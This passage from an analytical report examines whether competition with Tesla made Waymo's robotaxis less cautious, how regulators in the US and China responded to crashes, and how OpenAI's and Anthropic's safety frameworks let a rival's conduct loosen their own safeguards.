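Tesla fell far short of that. It had 42 robotaxis in Texas in August 2026, compared with Waymo's 577, and offered only a limited number of rides without a safety monitor, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. In this respect Tesla has been slower than Waymo to accept risk, whether out of caution or because its software was not ready.

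Tesla's monitors also make the two companies' crash records hard to compare. They sometimes take the wheel when a car can't merge back into traffic, and outsiders have no count of how often they prevent a collision. Calculating a fair crash rate for Tesla would require its mileage without monitors and a suitable group of human drivers to compare it with.

### The Cybercab and NHTSA's inquiries

Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the car has no steering wheel or brake pedal, so passengers cannot take control in an emergency. Tesla had registered 45 Cybercabs in Texas, according to Claims Journal (2026).

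American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA can check afterwards. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that Tesla launched the Cybercab while regulators were still rewriting rules that assume a human driver. NHTSA opened an inquiry on the day of the launch. According to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on its own view that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

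In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links and reported no crashes, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA will use the review only to decide whether the allegation deserves a full investigation. Neither inquiry is a finding against Tesla, but launching a car without manual controls before the rules are settled is evidence of a high tolerance for regulatory risk.

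### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to be so polite that other drivers dreaded getting stuck behind them. By September 2025, people in San Francisco were noticing a change. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) described two Waymos changing lanes in a tunnel, one that changed lanes without signalling, and one that police pulled over for an illegal U-turn. A pedestrian told her that a Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was past the front of the car.

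Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed to do this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, a Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

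This is the clearest evidence that Waymo deliberately loosened something, but it doesn't apply to every incident Bindley described. Ludwick defended crossing the double line. But Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully at stop signs, and the report of a rolling stop was second-hand. The illegal U-turn looks more like a mistake than a policy.

Ludwick's explanation is also plausible. San Francisco officials had been complaining about driverless cars blocking streets since long before Tesla had a robotaxi service, and a car that waits indefinitely behind a delivery truck can create hazards. His remark about expansion does show a commercial motive, but the competitor that mattered most to Bindley's passengers was Uber. One woman, who had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough, now thought they handled at least as well as an Uber driver. Waymo may well have made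 its cars drive more assertively to win customers from human drivers.

### Faster entry into new cities

In August 2025, Waymo offered driverless rides in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 cities, or 13 areas by another count. The figure of 15 comes from *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

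Waymo also spends less time preparing to open in a new city. In Phoenix, it offered test rides with a driver for more than three years before it opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020. In Dallas, it opened its service to everyone in August 2026, six months after the first riders tried it. Phoenix was Waymo's first city, so later cities were bound to take somewhat less time. Waymo told Reuters that it needs less testing in each new city because its software has more experience and because lessons from one city apply to the next.

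That is a reasonable argument, but nobody outside Waymo can check whether the company has reduced testing faster than the need for it has fallen. Aman Nalavade, a Waymo product manager, told Reuters that the company needed to understand each city's peculiarities and that there was "a lot of risk in doing this incorrectly". Waymo has kept its testing stages, including closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

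Waymo's rides grew more slowly than the number of cities it served. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its weekly paid rides rose by roughly 19,000 a month. After that they rose by about 13,000 a month on average, to more than half a million in November 2026. If Tesla's arrival made Waymo hurry, the effect appears in its expansion to new cities rather than in its ridership.

### Why Waymo's cars passed school buses

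American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for buses and then drove on too early. The company explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, a release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

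The assertive driving and the school-bus fault therefore both came from the aim of not obstructing traffic. Koopman suspected a similar cause in the Cruise crash. But Waymo's filing describes an unintended interaction between two parts of the software, and nothing in it suggests that managers chose to let cars pass school buses.

On 22 September, Waymo identified the first case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus. It approved a fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Its cars received 12 citations for this but caused no collisions. Before deciding on a recall in December, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

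The Austin school district counted 19 violations in the first months of the school year. In a letter published by NHTSA, the district said five came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix, because Waymo took another 12 days to update all its cars.

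Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it believed its software fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This refusal is stronger evidence of risk tolerance than the original fault. Pausing near schools for a few hours a day would have been a limited precaution, and a child could have been killed if Waymo was wrong about the fix.

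The fix does not seem to have been enough. The NTSB is investigating incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after Waymo updated its whole fleet. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

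Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That suggests some improvement, but schools were closed for part of that period, and violations lead to citations only if someone records them.

### Construction zones and the freeway pauses

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without them. Within six months it had a serious problem with construction zones. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes two sets of incidents:

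- In Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times, five of them on the same day.
- In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

The software either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. The day after the Bay Area incidents, it restricted freeway driving again and paused passengers' freeway rides nationwide. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles and installed new software in June.

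Waymo said in its filing that freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, while Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July. The dates may differ because Waymo first sent cars out without passengers.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered another construction closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Separately, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The California DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways on 11 November because they had kept entering construction zones despite the earlier fixes. The ban will last until Waymo can show that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

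Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, although the order covered only California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had been offering them in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), so the wider pause took freeway trips away from passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This made Waymo's service slower in Austin, where Tesla had launched. Waymo continued to test on freeways there and elsewhere with specialists behind the wheel.

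The pause is good but limited evidence against the idea that fear of Tesla has led Waymo to keep risky services running. In May Waymo stopped the day after the incidents, but in November the nationwide pause followed the DMV's order. By then Waymo knew that its first fix had failed, and a crash in Arizona or Texas would have been very hard to defend.

Waymo responded more quickly to flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed for a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road but did not stop. That same day, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive if such floods were likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo later issued a recall.

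### The deaths and injuries on record

A fatal crash involving a Waymo in Dallas in August 2026 is not evidence of careless driving by the company. Police told FOX 4 that a pedestrian was crossing Maple Avenue away from a crosswalk when another vehicle hit him and pushed him into the Waymo (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*).

Waymo said its car was travelling at about 24 mph when it detected him some 150 feet away, and that the car slowed down in case he entered its lane. It was moving at about 5 mph when the impact threw him against its left rear side, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026). The car stopped and stayed there. Police said nobody was at fault.

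The sequence of events resembles the Cruise crash of 2023, but Waymo's car did not speed up beforehand or move again afterwards, and the company released speed and detection data within days. These differences are consistent with Waymo having learned from Cruise's crash, though one crash cannot show that it did.

Waymo was also quick to disclose an earlier collision. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), and the child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, five days before it filed the required report. NHTSA still opened an investigation.

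Even Waymo's minor crashes produce readable public accounts. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes a car that was stopped for two pedestrians when it was in a collision with an SUV. The account omits the exact date and location but explains what the car was doing and why.

The broadest evidence comes from the company's own statistics. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports the following differences from comparable human drivers:

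| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% lower |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% lower |

In late 2025, when its cars had driven about 100 million miles, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. If both figures use the same benchmark, its rate of such crashes over the following 170 million miles must have been about 97% lower than that of human drivers. Serious crashes are so rare that this apparent improvement may be due to chance, but there is no sign that bolder driving increased the rate of serious injuries.

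Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that such figures give only a partial picture. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a record built over years may not describe the cars now on the road. He also argued that a company that wants to expand needs to be "magnitudes safer" than people, a higher standard than the one used in Waymo's comparison.

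Injury figures also exclude most of the failures described here. Cars that pass a school bus or enter a construction zone create a risk of serious harm, but these incidents aren't counted if the car doesn't hit anyone.

### Would growth alone explain the record?

Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. Between September 2025 and June 2026 they averaged more than three million a week. A fleet that drives more miles will encounter more floods and construction zones even if the company is just as cautious as before.

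Koopman told Business Insider that failures too rare to notice in a small fleet become impossible to ignore at around a hundred cars. A large fleet can also repeat the same mistake quickly, because every car runs the same software. This is probably why seven cars entered freeway construction lanes on a single day.

Growth explains the flood and construction recalls fairly well. Both cover software going back to March 2022, three years before Tesla's launch, so the weaknesses probably existed before Waymo had reason to worry about Tesla's robotaxis. As Waymo grew, its cars met these conditions more often, especially after it opened freeways to passengers.

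The increase in miles driven explains the school bus problem less well. Waymo's engineers found that fault while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing buses, and the company traced it to a particular software release. More miles can't explain the assertive driving at all, because Waymo introduced it deliberately.

Koopman said that companies had been unable to fix problems with floods and construction zones as fast as they found them. Waymo could have chosen to wait until its fixes were shown to work before adding cities. Reports in October 2026 said it planned to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars. The strongest argument that Tesla made Waymo less cautious is therefore that it pushed Waymo to grow faster than its safety work could support.

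### Is there a link to Tesla?

The timing suggests that competition with Tesla could have affected Waymo's caution. Waymo's assertive driving, freeway service and most of its new cities came after Tesla's launch in June 2025, and Waymo could have started to react earlier because Musk had already announced his plans. But Waymo's ridership had been growing faster before the launch than it did afterwards. Waymo was also already shortening its tests in new cities by August 2025, and two months is very little time to redesign an expansion programme.

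Waymo also had a reason to take Tesla seriously. An analyst at the research firm Forrester called Tesla's approach riskier but far cheaper to expand worldwide, and the investment research firm Morningstar expected Tesla to overtake Waymo in ride-hailing by the end of the decade. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a follower can make the leader less careful without overtaking it. But in August 2026 Tesla had fewer than a tenth as many cars in Texas as Waymo and was not close to overtaking it, and the closure of Cruise had made it easier still for Waymo to be careful.

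Comparing cities does little to show whether Tesla influenced Waymo. Waymo's cars passed school buses in Austin and also in Atlanta, where Tesla had no robotaxi service, but they ran the same software in both cities. Comparing Waymo with other companies is slightly more useful. In the summer of 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas, and Uber and the British developer Wayve won approval for supervised rides in London. When several companies expand at once, better technology and eager investors are a simpler explanation for the expansion than Tesla's behaviour.

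Waymo kept the precautions that Tesla's example most directly challenges. Extra sensors and detailed maps cost money and slow expansion, and Musk has called Waymo's approach "fragile". Waymo experimented with parts of Tesla's method but reported "challenges and limitations" in a 2024 research paper. Two months after Tesla's launch, current and former Waymo executives were still telling Reuters that mapping and testing each city was essential to safety.

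No executive or former employee quoted by Reuters, Bindley or Sataua attributes any change in Waymo's practice to Tesla, and neither does Waymo in its three recall filings. Volunteers in the race experiment tended to follow a rival's unsafe move, but there is no comparable evidence that Waymo did.

This silence is only moderately informative, because executives have little reason to admit that a competitor made them less careful, and a company has to explain in a recall filing what went wrong with the software but not why managers wanted to expand. Uber's obsession with Waymo became public only through a lawsuit, and the NTSB's investigation of the school-bus incidents may produce similar evidence about Waymo.

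## When has one firm's failure brought rules that bind every carmaker or robotaxi company?

American officials have usually restricted only the company whose cars failed. Arizona suspended Uber in 2018, and California suspended Cruise in 2023. The freeway ban described in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) also applies only to Waymo. Rules that bind every American developer have taken years, and few trace back to a single crash. In China, the industry ministry tightened its demands on all carmakers within three weeks of a fatal crash in 2025.

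### A national order to report crashes

In June 2021, more than three years after the Tempe crash, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. The agency's stated aims were transparency and safety (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles*, 2021). Until then, NHTSA had few sources of timely crash reports, and these varied by manufacturer, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

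The Tempe crash may have contributed to the order, but it doesn't explain the order's scope. After the crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments, not crash reports. The order also covers driver assistance, which played no part in Uber's crash. Tesla's driver assistance had already received much of the blame for a 2016 death in Florida, according to *Toyota Will “Pause” Testing of Autonomous Vehicles On Public Roads* (Eisenstein, 2018). A series of crashes at several companies explains the order better than Uber's failure alone.

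The order creates little work for careful companies. In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA estimates that about 110 companies will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on reports, or roughly 175 hours per company. Each report takes about two hours, so a company's workload depends on how many crashes it has to report. A careful company with a large fleet may therefore do more paperwork than a reckless one with a few dozen cars.

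Early in 2025 there was speculation that the new administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA kept it but made it less demanding. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025:

- Companies have five days instead of one to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or injures a pedestrian or cyclist.
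- They no longer have to report every minor crash involving an automated driving system. If the damage is $1,000 or less, they report it only if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.
- A crash involving driver assistance no longer counts merely because a truck towed a vehicle away. This helps companies that sell driver assistance, including Tesla.

NHTSA said the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often followed up only days later. Most companies also contacted it directly after a notable crash. With the longer deadline, NHTSA therefore probably loses little information from cooperative companies, but uncooperative companies have more time before they must report.

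The order has also helped NHTSA punish individual companies, including Cruise, which filed incomplete crash reports. NHTSA had planned to propose a rule that would make the order permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. But in May 2026 the agency was still relying on the temporary order and sought approval to extend it for three years.

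### New rules in California and Texas

A California law in force since July 2026 lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car commits a traffic violation. Before then, they could not write an ordinary traffic ticket for a car with nobody in the driver's seat. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2024, 11 months after the state suspended Cruise. The timing suggests a connection, but the earlier gap in the law affected every driverless car, and San Francisco officials had complained about both Cruise and Waymo.

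The DMV's revised regulations came in April 2026, two and a half years after the Cruise suspension. Their clearest link to Cruise is the department's new power to limit the size of one company's fleet. In 2023, it could only ask Cruise to reduce its fleet. But the regulations also allow driverless trucks and transit vehicles, so they were more than a response to a robotaxi crash, and they loosened some restrictions and tightened others.

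Texas now requires companies to get state authorisation before running a commercial driverless service. Governor Greg Abbott signed the law in June 2025, the month Tesla opened its service in Austin, and the requirement took effect in 2026. The law did not follow a crash as notorious as the one in Tempe. Tesla's arrival may have made the law more urgent, but the legislature had already been working on it for months.

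Both states' rules apply to every developer but make it easier to restrict a single company. Texas can now withdraw a company's authorisation, and California can restrict a company without fully suspending it.

### Why Congress has not passed a national law

In September 2017, six months before the Tempe crash, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act with support from both parties. The bill would have made testing easier across the country and limited state regulation. The Senate had not acted on it by the time of the crash.

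After Herzberg's death, Senator Richard Blumenthal said the technology had "a long way to go before it is truly safe". The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog called for a moratorium on testing on public roads. Congress imposed no moratorium and passed neither the SELF DRIVE Act nor its Senate counterpart, the AV START Act.

Opposition to the bills predated the crash, though the crash gave opponents a vivid example. R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an opinion article in favour of the bills, says the effort to pass them failed in 2017. It lists unions, trial lawyers and insurers among the opponents, who argued that the bills would weaken the states' responsibility for road safety and turn the public into crash test dummies.

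The article blames the failure for some of the more than 278,000 American road deaths between 2018 and 2024. That argument is weak for the early years because the cars were not ready, and a federal law could only have removed legal obstacles. Even Waymo did not yet offer driverless rides to the general public.

The dispute over state powers continues. A bill before Congress in March 2026 would have overridden all state and local rules. R Street's article reports that a renewed effort in the House faced the same opponents. Congress had still not passed a national law when the article appeared in 2026.

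### China's response to the Xiaomi crash

In late March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and three people died. The driver had taken over from the driver assistance system seconds earlier. On 16 April, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned nearly 60 representatives of carmakers, Insurance Journal reported. The ministry told them to stop using the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. It also required carmakers to get approval before using remote software updates to test and improve these systems in customers' cars.

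The ministry also told carmakers not to hold test events with customers before a product was finished, according to The Star's *China is reining in smart driving tech weeks after fatal crash* (2025). Li Auto and Xpeng had invited thousands of users to such events, so both had to change their practice after another company's crash. The rules could delay new driver assistance systems by months.

However, the tightening began before the crash. On 25 February, the ministry and the market regulator issued a notice on software updates, described in CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*. The notice required approval for updates that changed a car's main technical parameters. Carmakers also had to report accidents involving driver assistance within 48 hours, or within 24 if someone was hurt or killed. The ministry described its April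 meeting as a clarification of these requirements.

Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* describes a mandatory standard for driver assistance that takes effect in January 2027. The ministry began work on it in 2024, so the crash cannot have prompted it either. The limits on advertising terms and customer test events are more likely a response to the crash, because CMS's account of the February notice mentions neither.

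### The permit freeze after Baidu's outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan. They had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and were programmed to stop where they were, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries. Baidu's Wuhan service closed the next day.

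Authorities then suspended new permits for all companies, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Star, 2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start test projects or enter new cities. Three agencies also asked local governments to review their own safety monitoring.

Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze, and the ministries did not respond to questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Later events support Bloomberg's report. In July, *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reported that permits had resumed after nearly three months. The developer Momenta confirmed that it could now test in Shenzhen. The new permits allowed only testing, and each city had to complete its own safety review before granting them.

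The freeze affected Baidu's competitors mainly by limiting their growth. Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. Their shares fell by about 2% on the day the news broke, while Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9%. Price moves of this size are common in a single day, so they may partly reflect other news.

Baidu's own service in Wuhan also stayed closed for about four months before a partial restart in outlying districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The closure did not prevent Baidu from expanding abroad, and it began road tests in London with Uber in late July, while the Wuhan service was still shut.

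Safety was probably not the only reason for the freeze. Chinese regulators had also stopped granting permits for several months in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Baidu's robotaxis threatened taxi drivers' jobs. So public anger was enough to halt permits for every company, even without a major technical failure.

A similar breakdown happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. But Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox all expanded their services in 2026.

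In July 2026, China adopted a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, which takes effect in July 2027. It requires simulation, closed-course and road tests, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The draft that officials completed in June also required cars to respond sensibly on their own when communications fail. That requirement closely matches the Wuhan fault, but the standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024, so the outage may have influenced a project already under way.

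Shanghai's new testing rules address stranded cars more directly. Since 30 October, companies have had to send staff to an immobilised driverless test car within 15 minutes. By default, they must also employ one remote safety officer per car, though officials can allow one for every three cars. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a list whose compiler used language models and advises readers to check the official texts. The staffing rule is expensive for every company, including those whose cars have never stranded anyone.

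### Why officials restrict one company or all of them

| Case | Could officials withdraw permission? | Was one company clearly at fault? | Whom did they restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Arizona required no permit, but its governor ordered a stop | Largely | Uber |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes | Yes, for the dragging and the silence about it | Cruise |
| Xiaomi, 2025 | The cars belonged to customers and needed no robotaxi permit | Police were still investigating | All carmakers |
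| Baidu, 2026 | Yes | Yes, apparently a fault in its system | Baidu's Wuhan service, and all companies seeking new permits |
| Waymo, 2026 | Yes, including for freeways alone | Yes | Waymo |

Regulators can easily restrict one company when it needs a permit to operate. California could withdraw Cruise's permission overnight, but Chinese officials could not take thousands of Xiaomi cars from their owners in the same way. They could have penalised Xiaomi, but the driver had taken control before the crash, and the police had not finished their investigation. Officials could make rules on advertising and software updates without settling who was to blame.

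A careful rival also makes it easier to defend a sanction against one company. In San Francisco, the DMV could suspend Cruise without closing the whole industry because Waymo was operating there too. Such a sanction is harder to defend when several companies have the same problem. Driverless cars from more than one developer had interfered with police and other emergency workers, so on 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to all developers about a "clear pattern" of interference. The letter was not a new rule, but the agency demanded a remedy by the end of the month. The Next Web reported that the deadline passed without one.

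Baidu is the exception. Officials could blame one company and withdraw its permit, and its competitors' cars were still running, yet they restricted Baidu and also froze new permits for everyone else. One likely reason is that officials could not quickly check which other fleets also relied too heavily on remote connections, which would fit Barnett and King's account of the chemical industry.

The regulator's powers also matter. Chinese ministries could act through the cities that grant permits, and did within a month. NHTSA issues no such permits, so it could not have imposed the same freeze.

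### Did common rules burden careful companies or help them?

The permit freeze hurt companies that had not failed. It applied regardless of a company's safety record, and it did the most harm to companies that were about to expand.

California requires at least 50,000 miles in each testing phase, which is much easier for an established company. Waymo's cars drove more than three million miles a week in the first half of 2026, or 50,000 miles about every three hours. A newcomer with ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 50 days. The rule is almost no burden to Waymo and prevents a competitor from skipping tests, but it also delays a small company that is just as careful.

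China's advertising rules may have helped careful carmakers too. In February 2025, BYD put free "smart driving" features in at least 21 models, and competitors including Leapmotor and Toyota followed. In the middle of a price war, a carmaker that described its system modestly risked looking less advanced. A ban on exaggerated terms removes that disadvantage if all carmakers obey it. But analysts expected the stricter rules to raise costs, slow development and perhaps push weaker companies out of the market.

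Companies' positions give mixed evidence. In the United States, they objected to the paperwork in NHTSA's order, especially the one-day deadline. In 2023 NHTSA adopted some of the changes they wanted, and in 2025 it adopted more. When it proposed to extend the order in 2026, it received 14 comments from companies, safety advocates, state officials and others. Most supported the extension, but NHTSA's summary does not break that support down by group.

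Waymo's chief executive has spoken in favour of regulation, while Tesla has resisted standardised reporting. These positions make sense if common rules help the more careful company. But Waymo is also the market leader, so it would benefit from rules that delay newcomers even if those rules made no one safer. WeRide's statement that it supported the Chinese authorities' efforts is even weaker evidence, because the company needed those authorities to grant its next permits.

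A higher minimum standard helps a careful company only if officials enforce it. In August 2026, four Chinese agencies began a year of checks on carmakers, including whether they had tested their driving software adequately and whether their marketing matched what their cars could do. The checks began 16 months after the ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating.

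## Do frontier AI labs loosen their safeguards when rivals do?

Outsiders have to infer from timing whether Tesla's conduct changed Waymo's, but two frontier AI labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have described in writing how a rival's conduct could change their own safeguards. The descriptions are in their safety frameworks, the published policies in which labs promise specific safeguards for dangerous capabilities before going further.

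### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold could make an existing danger much worse, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

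There is an exception for when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote when it announced the framework in April 2025, "we may adjust our requirements". The company would have to:

- confirm rigorously that the rival has done this
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
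- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause is based on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to the danger that already exists. If a rival's unguarded model will help a criminal plan a cyberattack, a refusal from OpenAI's model may only send the criminal to the rival. That argument is reasonable for misuse by outsiders, but much weaker for the danger that a model acts harmfully on its own, because a rival's failure to control its model does not make it safer for OpenAI to leave its own uncontrolled. The framework covers both dangers, but the clause does not distinguish between them.

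The last condition limits how far OpenAI could loosen its safeguards, but that limit depends on the safeguards of the least careful developer. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. A third lab with the same clause could do the same. OpenAI itself would judge whether its drop increased overall risk.

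Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the document, concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment in any case, partly because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models.

When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. This part of the framework is less conspicuous but may matter more, because it appears to let a rival's weak safeguards influence an ordinary release decision without a public announcement.

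The clause seems to have remained in place until at least autumn 2026. In May, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company announced a rewrite of the framework in August but was still using it to classify models in September.

OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its test for accepting remaining risk does not mention what other developers do. If OpenAI relaxed its voluntary framework because of a rival, it would still have to meet those obligations.

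### Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

The promise had never been absolute. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, trace an escape clause back to the first version. Anthropic had widened it considerably by the time OpenAI wrote its own:

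| Policy | Conduct by a rival that matters | What the lab may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, while pressing the US government to act |
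| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, under four conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All close competitors have strong safeguards, or no competitor is close | Must match strong competitors, or use its lead to be careful |

Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Under the 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it starts with more modest safeguards and promises stronger ones only in certain circumstances, which an appendix on competitors describes.

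Two of these promises apply to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This resembles the two-team race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows.

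If competitors have such models, or soon will, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety, but only when it has strong evidence that all of them have strong safeguards. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to loosen safeguards would be greatest. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover. It also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

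### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. It says that if one lab pauses development to build safeguards while the rest continue, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful lab would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the field. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to commit itself unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

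In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons less related to rivals. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high either, and a longer laboratory trial was ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but such uncertain evidence persuades few people. The political climate had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

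Some of the safeguards were probably beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND says it is "currently not possible" to meet SL5, its security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

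This is the clearest case of a leading lab citing competition as a reason to weaken a safety commitment. The admission is awkward for a company known for caution, which makes it more credible, although competition is also a convenient excuse. Anthropic was responding to what it expected rivals to do, not to what a particular rival had done. In its policy, it writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and it names no competitor. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year, so a rival's release in early 2026 cannot have prompted it.

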